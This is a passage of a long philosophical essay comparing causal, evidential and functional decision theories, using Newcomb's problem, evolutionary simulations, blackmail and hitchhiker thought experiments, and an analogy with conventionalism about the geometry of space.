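| Average payoff if everyone follows EDT | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Average payoff if everyone follows CDT | $501,000 | $11,000 |

Retraining doesn't change where anyone went to school, so the first predictor still fills half the boxes, and people who take both come out $1,000 ahead. The second predictor detects the retraining and adjusts which boxes it fills. Nobody could distinguish the two predictors by their records alone, but someone could do so by retraining a few people and checking whether the predictions about those people changed.

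EDT can beat CDT even when responsiveness is very low. If the first predictor scanned one person in every 500 without error and looked up schools for the rest, Δ would be 0.002, and EDT would beat CDT by an average of $1,000 per person.

The table is unfair to EDT in one respect, because Sjölander's EDT followers compare averages across the whole population and ignore what they know about themselves. The tickle defence applies to the first predictor, with schooling in place of a desire to smoke. A North graduate who knows how the predictor works already knows that it has predicted one-boxing for her, so she takes both boxes under EDT too. EDT does worse than CDT here only if people don't know what the predictor bases its predictions on or don't use what they know.

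An FDT follower who understood both predictors would also take two boxes from the first and one from the second. A brain scan can reveal her reasoning, but a school record, like a lesion, contains no model of it. Her payoff would equal the best figure in each column. A CDT follower would take both boxes from either predictor, even if she could see the whole table.

### Simulated populations

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper had agents following FDT and CDT compete in computer simulations. After each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% mutated into a random type.

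One simulation used Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Box A held 1,000, Box B held either 10,000 or nothing, and the predictor was 99% accurate. An FDT agent, who takes only Box B when both boxes are full, can expect 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 a round. A CDT agent can expect 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. Topper started with 3,000 agents, half of each type, and ran 100 generations of 100 rounds each. FDT spread so quickly that a population of only CDT agents reached the same result after 200 generations, once mutation had produced the first FDT agents.

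He then drew the payoffs and the accuracy at random, keeping the accuracy above one-half. FDT took over in three of the first six runs. In the others, leaving Box A presumably did not pay, and FDT agents then behave exactly like CDT agents. For a predictor of accuracy p, leaving Box A pays when

(content of Box A) / (content of a full Box B) < 2 − 1/p

If the two payoffs are drawn independently and the larger is assigned to Box B, this holds about 61% of the time, so three runs out of six is roughly as expected.

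FDT succeeds in these runs because of the kind of predictor Topper programmed. The predictor bases each prediction on the act that the agent's own theory will produce, so a switch from FDT to CDT immediately changes the prediction. A predictor based on ancestry could start out just as accurate and favour CDT. A CDT mutant born into an FDT family would find Box B full and collect 11,000 while its relatives collected 10,000, and its descendants would inherit the advantage.

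Another simulation used the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs (10, 7, 4 and 1) and the same types of agent (FDT agents, defectors and unconditional cooperators) as the earlier example, but each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. With equal numbers of each type, FDT agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. Topper ran the simulation with 10,000 agents for 750 generations, and FDT came to dominate.

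When he varied the signal, FDT gained an advantage only when the signal's accuracy was about 0.65 or higher. As in the earlier example, cooperating is the better choice only if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate too. Here, the chance that the partner is an FDT agent who has also received the right signal must be better than even. If the cooperators have died out and FDT agents and defectors are equally common, that requires an accuracy of about 0.64. With a less accurate signal, FDT agents always defect and spread no faster than CDT agents.

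FDT also won when CDT agents started with a large majority, which Topper takes as evidence that FDT can invade a CDT population. But FDT seems to have needed mutation to become common enough for its agents to benefit from cooperating, which weakens this evidence. Without mutation, the population stayed at about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent. According to Topper, FDT agents began cooperating with each other only when the two types were about equally common. Mutation assigns types at random, so it pushes an uneven population towards equal shares regardless of how well each type performs.

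In the last simulation, agents guessed a number between 0 and 100, and the target was two-thirds of the average guess. Some agents guessed at random. FDT agents worked out what all the others would guess, including other FDT agents, while CDT agents left other CDT agents out of the calculation. With equal numbers of the three types, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is the target, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

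But CDT doesn't require an agent to ignore other followers of CDT. She can predict their guesses while believing that her own guess has no effect on them. Topper concedes that this part of the model is shallow. He also left EDT out of all the simulations, saying that it is unpopular and has its own problems. He told the FDT agents which other choices depended on their decision procedure, though nobody yet knows how to work this out in general.

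### Acts, policies and theories

In 2010 Yudkowsky proposed classifying decision problems by which facts about the agent can affect her payoff. In an action-determined problem, her payoff depends only on acts she has performed. In a decision-determined problem, it can also depend on what sort of choice she makes, even if someone responds to that choice before she makes it. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined, because her payoff depends on her choice both when the predictor fills Box B and when she takes the money. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but not vice versa.

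Yudkowsky argued that no theory can outdo CDT on action-determined problems. For the wider class of decision-determined problems, he described an agent who lists the possible choices, works out the average payoff for people who make each one, and makes the choice with the highest average. By construction, nobody can systematically earn more on these problems than this agent. He claimed only that one could build such an agent, and left open whether she would be rational.

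An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the difference in a more ordinary situation. An agent is stranded in the desert, and a passing driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. If the driver looks up whether she has repaid people before, he is relying on her past acts. A follower of CDT can handle this by keeping her promises now to have a good reputation later.

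If the driver judges by her face, a reputation doesn't help her. Suppose he can tell with 70% accuracy whether she will pay, and being left behind is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. On average, she loses $300,700 if she would pay and $700,000 if she would not. A follower of CDT would keep her money once in town, since she has already had her ride, so her face may show in the desert that she won't pay. People can read each other's intentions to some extent, so a weaker version of this problem is probably common.

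The payoff can also depend on what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. With transparent boxes, someone who would take both if they were full may never see them full. Yudkowsky and Soares give another example, mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that, once started, will publish a secret unless the agent pays $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000 and hurt the blackmailer too, so the blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

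Under both CDT and EDT, an agent who receives the threat pays, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, and this makes her a good target. Under FDT she refuses, so a perfect predictor never threatens her. If the blackmailer wrongly expects 0.09% of refusers to pay, an agent with a policy of refusing loses an average of $900, less than the $1,000 that payers lose. An FDT follower who does receive a threat at this error rate still refuses, and loses the million. At an error rate of 0.11%, the average loss from refusing is $1,100, and FDT recommends paying.

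In such cases, the agent's reward depends on its whole policy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that runs a copy of a learning program at each step. The copy is given the same history as the original, except that all past rewards are zero. The original gets a reward of 1 if it does what the copy does, and −1 otherwise. Two programs can therefore perform the same acts and receive different rewards. For example, a program might learn from its rewards that it does better by ignoring them, and continue only while later rewards confirm this. Its copy is given only zeros, which can't confirm it, so the copy may act differently.

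*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls environments of this kind policy-dependent. They cause trouble for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which acts bring the most reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved that a program that estimates the value of each act from experience can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose acts are all best given that the program follows that policy. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but they also found cases where the program normally never settles on any policy.

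For example, suppose a program plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, sometimes taking one box and sometimes both. The predictor knows how often the program takes one box, but not what it will do on a given round, and puts $1,000,000 in Box B with that probability. A program that takes one box 90% of the time averages $900,000 on the rounds when it takes one box and $901,000 on the rounds when it takes both. It therefore learns to take both more often, so Box B is full less often, until the program gets only $1,000 a round. This predictor is highly responsive but not necessarily accurate. When the program takes each option half the time, the predictor is right only half the time.

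Finally, a payoff can depend on the agent's decision theory itself. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, regardless of what they do.

| The payoff depends on | Example | What does best |
|---|---|---|
| The act performed | A driver who checks the agent's past repayments | CDT, if the agent's beliefs are correct |
| The policy | Transparent boxes, mechanical blackmail | Any theory that leads to the best policy, which is the aim of FDT and UDT |
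| The theory followed | A mind reader who pays followers of EDT | The theory that the mind reader favours |

Sjölander's two main conditions mark roughly the same boundaries. If a theory affects the payoff only through the act, the problem belongs in the first row. He assumes that theories recommending the same act lead to the same predictions, so the predictions don't depend on how people reach their decisions. This keeps Newcomb's problem out of the third row.

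### Fair problems

A predictor who treats people differently depending on their decision theory can make any theory lose. For any theory T, a mind reader could give $1,000 to everyone except followers of T, regardless of what anyone does. A follower of T who saw this coming might change theories in advance, but the mind reader could also withhold the money from anyone who had ever followed T. Since T could be FDT, EDT, CDT or anything else, no theory does best in every environment, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept.

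Environments of this kind make environment-relativism's standard for a correct theory too easy to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that tells people to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards exactly the people who follow it. If a theory were correct relative to any environment in which it does best, this rule would be the correct decision theory relative to the predictor's environment.

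The usual remedy is to count only fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. *Decision Theories*, an introduction published on the forum LessWrong, similarly defends Newcomb's problem by arguing that the outcome depends on the act the predictor expects, not on the reasoning behind it. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT does at least as well as its rivals on all fair problems, and report that they could not construct a counterexample. They have not proved this, and a proof would need an exact definition of fairness, which they lack.

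One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples shows why fairness is hard to define. A player and a copy of an FDT agent each press one of two buttons, and the player wins $1,000 if they press different ones. The game seems fair because the payoff depends only on which buttons they press. But if the copy always does what the original does, the FDT agent can never win, while followers of other theories can. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of a CDT agent, but they don't know how to find the matching game for every problem and theory.

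Topper's prisoner's dilemma also looks unfair by their standard. FDT agents decide whether to cooperate based on a signal of their opponent's type. Even when an unconditional cooperator and an FDT agent both cooperate, other FDT agents will usually defect against the unconditional cooperator and cooperate with the FDT agent. An agent's payoff therefore depends partly on which theory it follows, and this favours FDT.

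Causal theorists have a different complaint, which is that Newcomb's problem is itself rigged. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a predictor who richly rewards people it expects to be irrational will make irrational people rich, and that this doesn't count against rationality. A causal theorist might call a problem fair only if its payoffs depend on acts people have actually performed, and CDT does best on those problems. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow payoffs that depend on predicted acts, and FDT often beats CDT on those problems. Each side can therefore define fairness in a way that favors its own theory.

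## Whether describing the environment ends the disagreement

Two cosmologists who disagree about the curvature of space expect different measurements. If one thinks space is slightly open and the other thinks it is slightly closed, they predict slightly different apparent sizes for patches of the microwave background, and a good enough telescope could show that one of them is wrong. A causal theorist and an evidential theorist can disagree about Newcomb's problem without expecting anything different to happen. Both expect most one-boxers to leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand, and they would accept the same odds in a bet on how much the next participant will win. Both also think that nothing the agent does now can change what is in Box B.

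The most serious objection to environment-relativism is that a decision theory, unlike a physical geometry, doesn't describe the environment. Physical geometries compete to describe the same space, and a geometry with the wrong curvature is false of it. A decision theory turns any description of an environment into advice, and both CDT and EDT can do this whether or not the environment contains predictors. A complete description of the agent's surroundings therefore lets each theorist apply her own theory but gives her no reason to switch to the other.

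It is hard to see how describing the environment could settle the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory. The two theories agree when an act gives no evidence about anything it doesn't cause. In the cases where they disagree, both sides already know about the predictor or the copy, and they used that knowledge to reach their different answers.

A relativist could reply that the two theorists disagree only about what it means for a decision theory to do well, or that they have different games in mind. Evidentialists can break the tie more quickly by pointing out which theory's followers end up with more money.

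### Why one-boxers are rich

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells states this challenge as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer in Newcomb's problem than followers of CDT, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't. Wells thinks this is the best way to state the argument, because a version that assumed the rational option is the one with the highest expected return, calculated from the probability of each state given the act, would be assuming EDT.

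In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, there was no million to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

Lewis wanted to know whether evidentialists had to accept this reply, so he looked for a case in which they would lose out instead. Suppose the predictor announces that he will fill Box B only for people he expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. If one-boxing is irrational, he fills the box for one-boxers, which makes one-boxing rational under EDT. If two-boxing is irrational, he fills it for two-boxers, which makes two-boxing rational. If the options are tied, he never fills the box, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more and they aren't tied. Every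 case leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor is possible.

An evidentialist therefore can't be sure, as she chooses, that the predictor has richly rewarded the choice she thinks irrational, whereas a two-boxer is sure of this. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the debate was a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently take their money as proof that one-boxing is rational, and two-boxers can consistently deny that it proves anything.

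Joyce gave a similar reply in a dialogue, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Rachel takes the $1,000, while Irene refuses it and is rich. Rachel explains that the psychologist who made the prediction knew she was the type to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce argues that Rachel can admit she does, because she is wishing for Irene's options and not endorsing Irene's choice.

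Wells makes the same point with eye colour. Suppose an observer fills Box B for people with blue eyes, and blue-eyed people happen to take one box while green-eyed people take both. The blue-eyed people end up far richer, but they would have been richer still if they had taken both boxes. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem if the predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have.

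The analogy is less damaging to EDT than it looks. An agent who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about Box B from her choice, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes in that case, as Wells points out. A participant in Newcomb's problem usually doesn't know what her brain scan showed. Evidentialists consider this difference crucial, while causalists consider it irrelevant.

Yudkowsky objects that Rachel should not envy Irene. It makes sense to envy someone's genes if a predictor rewards genes, but this predictor rewards a predicted choice, whatever reasoning led to it, and Rachel could have made that choice. He advises her, "Just do the act you envy." He compares calling the one-boxers lucky to saying that people who stay back from a cliff have an unfair advantage over people who jump.

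In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell replies that Rachel doesn't envy the act. She would most like to have a one-boxer's disposition while the predictor is at work, and then surprise everyone by taking both boxes. Chappell adapts a story of Parfit's to show why the disposition and the act need separate assessments. Tom, who always carries out his threats, straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe does so, and later takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Tom can see this and leaves him alone, until one day a mental glitch makes Tom threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat, and both die. According to Chappell, Joe was right to take the pill, but it doesn't follow that ignoring the last threat was rational.

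Some commenters answered that Chappell's examples punish people for how they reason, whereas theories like UDT are meant for situations in which only what people would do matters. That is a fair answer to another of Chappell's examples, in which a demon tortures anyone who is too rational, but it doesn't help with Joe, because Tom responds only to what Joe would do. A defender of UDT has to say that Joe's policy was good and that he was unlucky, as she does about mechanical blackmail.

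Yudkowsky's distinction between rewarding choices and rewarding ways of thinking is not enough to identify fair tests, because a predictor that looks only at choices can still be biased against a theory. *How can we compare decision theories?* starts from any problem in which a theory and one of its rivals lead to different choices. The predictor simulates the agent in that problem, then offers her two envelopes. The right one holds $1,000, and the left one holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent made the rival's choice and nothing otherwise. A follower of the first theory can't get the million, although the predictor never examined her reasoning. A commenter replied that she loses only because she didn't know, when she made the first choice, what the predictor would use it for.

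### Who faces the same choice

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post with the same title as Lewis's article, Schwarz imagines giving a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT can order from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT, because the two groups weren't offered the same choice. Comparing people's winnings is informative only if they face the same choice, and Schwarz argues that each theory has its own view of when they do.

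Schwarz, a causalist, thinks two people face the same choice only if everything relevant outside their control is the same, including what is in Box B. A one-boxer with a full box, who chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, therefore faces a different choice from a two-boxer with an empty box, who chooses between nothing and $1,000. Among people with the same contents in Box B, two-boxers always do better. Ahmed, an evidentialist, thinks two people face the same choice if they have the same information when they choose. All participants in Newcomb's problem then face the same choice, and one-boxers do better. Defenders of FDT seem to count even people who see different things in the transparent boxes as facing the same choice. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his own way of counting without assuming CDT, and thinks the others have the same problem.

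Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, shows how little the two sides disagree about. Gallow's paper is a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. They agree on how to calculate the average return from each act in the circumstances that a one-boxer or a two-boxer should expect, which is the calculation behind Jeffrey's requirement of ratifiability. If the predictor is 90% reliable, it gives four averages:

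| | In the circumstances a one-boxer expects | In the circumstances a two-boxer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Take Box B alone | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica and Chloe accept every number in the table. Erica compares $900,000 with $101,000, because each of them should expect the circumstances that go with her own choice. Chloe compares the two numbers within each column, where two-boxing wins by $1,000, because she thinks a fair comparison gives both players the same opportunities.

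Both ways of comparing have difficulties with other problems. Erica asks Chloe about a game with a black door and a white door, in which a predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind the door it expected the player not to choose. A player who chooses black can expect to average $20, but in the same circumstances she would have averaged $80 by choosing white. The same is true with the colours reversed, so by Chloe's standard both choices are irrational. Chloe then stops judging single acts and considers strategies that select each door with some probability. She eventually arrives at a new causal theory, on which the sign of a rational player is how much wealth she creates, not how much she ends up with.

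Schwarz uses an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius that is awkward for Erica. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever she hears, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. If she follows EDT, she bets on the weaker team every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A follower of CDT bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

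Ahmed replies that one should compare only people who have heard the same thing from the predictor. Red Sox backers do better than Yankees backers both among people who know they will win and among people who know they will lose. They do worse overall because they are told they will win only 10% of the time, compared with 90% for Yankees backers. Schwarz objects that this standard amounts to judging decision rules by whether they agree with EDT, and that the argument from one-boxers' riches had seemed to need no such premise.

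Wells considers Arntzenius's argument subtly flawed and offers another case against EDT. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill in a box. The agent must take the box but can choose whether to pay $3,000 for it or nothing. A predictor forecasts her choice and then sets a light. The predictor turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that she will pay nothing, and off if the box holds the bill and the forecast is that she will pay. Otherwise the predictor tosses a coin to decide. She may look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

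Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake. The average results are as follows:

| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | Gain $3,000 | Lose $3,667 | Lose $2,000 |
| Pay nothing for the box | Gain $2,667 | Lose $4,000 | Gain $1,000 |

If she follows EDT and looks at the light, she will pay for the box whether the light is on or off. She can predict this, and before looking she would much rather not pay. So she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free in either case, and gains $1,000 on average.

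A fair coin determines what is in the box, so the evidentialist can't complain that the game favoured causalists, and Wells concludes that EDT is false. One reply is that the evidentialist would do just as well as a causalist if she could bind herself to look at the light and then pay nothing. Wells answers that the causalist can't bind herself either, but still does better than the evidentialist.

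This is stronger evidence against EDT than the baseball case, because the evidentialist pays to avoid free information and can see that a causalist would do better. But the case still isn't neutral. As the table shows, among people who see the light in the same state, those who pay for the box do better. They do worse overall because the light is on for only a quarter of them, compared with three-quarters of the people who pay nothing. Someone who compares only people with the same information can still say that paying for the box was the better choice each time.

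### Eight questions about which theory is better

A relativist can treat all this as support. If the two sides agree about the facts and about every average, perhaps they are just using different performance measures, and each theory is correct relative to an environment and a measure together. Gerdes defends a view of this kind in *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, holding that arguing about the best decision theory is like arguing about the best programming language, and unlike arguing about the chemical structure of benzene. A real agent will do whatever her makeup and the laws of physics determine, so anyone comparing theories has to ask what would happen if something were different, and there are many things they could vary.

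Gerdes lists eight questions that "which theory is better?" might mean, and names a winner for only the first two. CDT wins if a miracle overrides the agent's makeup at the moment of choice, because the prediction no longer has to match what she does. EDT wins if we ask which choices go with the best results among actual agents, which Gerdes regards as essentially the definition of EDT. The other answers depend on the scenario. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable brain scanner, they work out like this:

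| What makes one theory better than another | CDT or EDT |
|---|---|
| 1. A miracle at the moment of choice makes the agent do what the theory recommends, and she gets more | CDT, by $1,000 |
| 2. Agents who in fact choose as the theory recommends get more | EDT |
| 3. Agents who in fact adopt the theory get more | EDT |
| 4. A miracle gives the agent, when she is first made, a makeup that leads to the choices the theory recommends, and she gets more | EDT |
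| 5. A miracle at that point makes her apply the theory itself, and she gets more | EDT |
| 6. Agents whose makeup inclines them to adopt the theory, once they consider it, get more | EDT, if they consider it before the scan |
| 7. Programmers who build agents that make the recommended choices produce richer agents | EDT |
| 8. Programmers who accept the theory themselves produce richer agents | A tie, if they foresee the problem |

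The last answer is a tie because building a program that takes one box causes the predictor to fill the box. A programmer who follows CDT and knows that her program will face Newcomb's problem therefore builds it to take one box. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a program that follows CDT and can rewrite itself would turn itself into a one-boxer if it expected to face the problem.

A different environment changes some of these answers. If the predictor looks up which school people attended, actual one-boxers are still much richer than actual two-boxers, so EDT wins on the second question. But a new makeup doesn't change where anyone went to school, so CDT wins by $1,000 on the fourth. A demon who punishes followers of EDT could reverse the answers to the third and fifth questions without affecting the fourth, since the demon might spare people who make the same choices for other reasons.

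Even the second question is too imprecise to have the answer Gerdes gives. In the baseball example, people who follow EDT lose 70 cents a game, and people who follow CDT gain 70 cents. EDT wins by definition only if we compare people who have the same information.

Schwarz similarly concludes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that whether followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT depends on the environment, on how one measures success, and on what the agents care about. An engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole life has a different question from an agent who is facing a blackmailer now.

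The engineer also has options besides changing the decision theory. Suppose twins face a prisoner's dilemma where each gets a year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If each twin cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, silence is never worse than confessing, and it is better if the other twin is silent too. Two such twins can follow CDT and stay silent. Schwarz would build a successful agent for a world like ours in this way, although the agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes. So specifying both the environment and the engineer's measure may still leave several good designs that use different decision theories.

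In another of Schwarz's examples, it is unclear whose outcomes should count. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them, and he is miserable. A follower of CDT in his position has no children and a better life, so FDT does worse if we count only people who exist. A defender of FDT could also count the people who would never have been born, but that would be another choice of measure.

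Gerdes's critics disagreed about whether there is anything more to discover. Gerdes compares decision theories to models of computation, such as Turing machines and quantum computers, and points out that nobody asks which model is true. One commenter replied that computer scientists can still prove that some models are equivalent and some more powerful than others, and expected a similar ranking of decision theories, with some better than others. Another answered that the meaning of "better" was what was in dispute. Computer scientists share a standard of power, the range of problems a machine can solve, but decision theorists have no comparable standard.

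Another commenter compared decision theory to chemistry. Before modern chemistry, people thought about materials in terms of the classical elements, distillation, metalworking and cooking. They might well have concluded that each way of thinking had its uses and that none was best, but chemists then found one far more accurate and useful than all of them. Decision theory has already gained probability theory and expected utility, and the commenter thought that UDT and other recent work made more such discoveries likely.

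A critic replied that describing the environment ends the disagreement only if the purpose of decision theory is to build useful agents or make good predictions. People who argue about whether EDT commits them to cooperating with agents elsewhere in a multiverse seem to want a fact about what is rational.

The critic's argument is more convincing about EDT and CDT. Chemistry replaced its predecessors by predicting what substances would do, and EDT and CDT don't differ in what they predict. Part of decision theory could still undergo something like the chemical revolution. For example, a follower of FDT could use a general account of subjunctive dependence to work out which other agents' choices depend on her decision procedure. But the account would not settle whether she should hold the contents of Box B fixed when she compares her options.

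Gerdes thinks that once someone has picked a precise question, there is nothing left to debate. Causalists are unlikely to agree, because they don't regard the first question as one of eight equally good ones. Schwarz, for instance, thinks practical rationality consists in making the best of one's situation. He also denies that CDT asks the agent to imagine departing from her own decision procedure. When she considers taking one box, he writes, she imagines that her procedure leads her to do so. The relativist can explain how each side's answer follows from its measure, but each side also thinks its own measure is the right one for an agent deciding what to do.

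### One game or two

The relativist can draw a different defence from Wolpert and Benford's two games. If one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games, they no more contradict each other than geometers studying different spaces do, and a fuller description of the environment would show which game the agent is in. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question "is not properly posed", and that it has a single correct answer once someone specifies the game.

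The two games conflict because the agent's choice is correlated with the prediction in the one-boxer's game and independent of it in the two-boxer's. But Wolpert and Benford's proof leaves an exception, since both descriptions can fit an agent who is certain to make one particular choice.

The exception is a serious problem for the relativist. If someone always takes both boxes, her choices and winnings fit both descriptions, so nothing that has happened to her shows which game she is in. Always taking one box would have made her close to a million dollars a time in the one-boxer's game, but would have cost her $1,000 a time in the two-boxer's game. An experimenter could retrain her before the brain scan and watch the predictions change, but causalists expect that too, and deny only that she can change the prediction at the time she chooses.

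Causalists would say that the usual statement of the problem already rules out the one-boxer's game. Wolpert and Benford report that Nozick stated the problem so as to exclude backward causation. Evidentialists accept that the choice doesn't influence the prediction and still take one box, because they think the agent should evaluate each option by what she would learn about the prediction from choosing it. The two sides can therefore agree on the causal structure as well as the probabilities.

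Wolpert and Benford also argue that it makes no difference if the "prediction" comes after the choice. The predictor could watch what the agent does and then fill the box. In this version, they say, the one-boxer thinks the predictor can see her choice, and the two-boxer thinks she can hide it. But a follower of CDT who knew that the predictor would watch her before filling the box would take one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to put the money in. She takes both only when the box has been filled first. A model in which the order doesn't matter leaves out the causal relation that she cares about. Wolpert and Benford left causation out on purpose, because they consider it a controversial concept and wanted to use only probability and expected utility.

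A defender of FDT could add a third game, in which the agent sets the output of her decision procedure, which determines both her choice and the prediction. Each new theory of what an agent controls would add another game. Telling an agent which game she is playing therefore amounts to telling her which theory to follow, which is what the relativist had hoped to learn from the environment.

Wolpert and Benford's argument helps when two people have imagined different predictors. If one pictures a predictor that sees the future and the other pictures one that checks school records, they should expect different things to happen, and they may stop disagreeing once they notice the difference. The argument doesn't help when a causalist and an evidentialist have both read a full account of the same brain scanner and still disagree.

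### Measures and rulers

Environment-relativism therefore needs a performance measure, and the comparison with geometry allows for one up to a point. For Reichenbach, the curvature of space is a matter of fact once we adopt a definition of equal length. Similarly, we have to specify which agents face the same choice before we can find out which theory's followers earn more. Once Sjölander has adopted the policy-maker's measure, for example, whether a population would do better under CDT or EDT is a factual question.

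A one-boxer might also argue that two-boxers, who attribute every loss to unequal opportunities, resemble someone who keeps Euclid's geometry by adding a force that distorts every ruler. But nobody can detect such a force apart from the non-Euclidean measurements it was added to explain, whereas anyone can open Box B and see that the two-boxer's was empty. Two-boxers are right that the opportunities were unequal. The two sides disagree about whether that makes it unfair to compare their winnings.

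The comparison with geometry fails because the choice between Chloe's measure and Erica's can affect what an agent does. In Poincaré's heated sphere, one person can say that space is hyperbolic and another that the rulers shrink, and they will still agree about how many steps it takes to walk anywhere, so a traveller could switch descriptions without changing her route. An agent who switches from Chloe's measure to Erica's, and acts on it, gives up $1,000.

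Physicists could also choose a convention without relying on their views about the curvature of space. They treated their instruments as undistorted because it made physics simpler, and cosmologists who disagree about the sign of Ω_K all use that convention. In decision theory, the disagreement is about the convention itself. Convenience can't settle it either, because a measure is convenient only for some purpose, and how to choose what to adopt for a purpose is one of the questions decision theories address.

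Followers of CDT and EDT don't always choose their own theory when deciding which one to live by. A follower of CDT, like the program that rewrites itself, would choose to become a one-boxer before the brain scan. In Wells's game with the light, a follower of EDT who could bind herself in advance would choose to follow CDT. Geometers never had this difficulty, because geometric axioms include no advice about which ruler to use.

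## One rule for an agent that does not know its environment

The geometries of Euclid and Bolyai turned out to be special cases of a single framework. In his 1854 lecture, *On the Hypotheses which lie at the Bases of Geometry*, Riemann treated curvature as a quantity that can take any value, and each of the older geometries follows from choosing a particular value. If decision theory has a similar framework, an agent does not need to identify her environment before she picks a theory. She could use one rule everywhere, with whatever she knows about predictors and copies as input.

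Riemann started from the length of a very short step. On a flat plane, a step that changes the coordinates by dx and dy has a length of √(dx² + dy²), by Pythagoras's theorem. On a surface of constant curvature α, his formula is

ds = √(dx² + dy²) / (1 + ¼α(x² + y²))

When α is zero, the formula reduces to Pythagoras's theorem. When α is −1, a coordinate step of 0.03 taken at a coordinate distance of 1 from the origin is 0.04 long. The same step gets longer without limit as its coordinate distance from the origin approaches 2, so nobody could reach the edge, as in Klein's disc. When α is 1, the step at coordinate distance 1 is 0.024 long. A traveller who went outwards from the origin through every coordinate value would cover a distance of π, which is the distance between the poles along the surface of a sphere of radius 1.

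If the curvature also differs from place to place, a solid body can no longer move everywhere without stretching. Riemann held that only experience could reveal the curvature of actual space. A counterpart in decision theory would therefore need a formula with a variable part, and something in the agent's surroundings that determines it.

### Two ways of supposing

The best candidate for the formula is Joyce's, which EDT and CDT share apart from their rules for supposing that the agent does an act. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga allows any rule that gives consistent probabilities and makes the act certain. EDT's rule is ordinary conditional probability. Under Lewis's version of CDT, the agent keeps her probabilities for the causal hypotheses K and learns A within each one. If P_A(w) is the probability of a possible world w once she supposes that she does A, then

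P_A(w) = Σ P(K) × P(w | A and K)

Joyce's formula allows many rules for supposing, but it still excludes some views of rational choice. Elga proved that no possible rule for supposing gives causalists everything they want. In his first case, an agent is fairly confident that a certain set of deterministic laws is true. She can raise her hand to endorse the laws or keep it down to deny them, and she cares only about being right, so she should obviously raise it.

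In the second case, she has the same beliefs and options but different desires. She very much wants the world to have had a "hand-raising past", meaning a state in 1900 from which those laws would guarantee that she raises her hand now. She also slightly prefers to keep her hand down. Since she can't influence the past, causalists should advise her to keep it down, for the same reason they advise taking both boxes.

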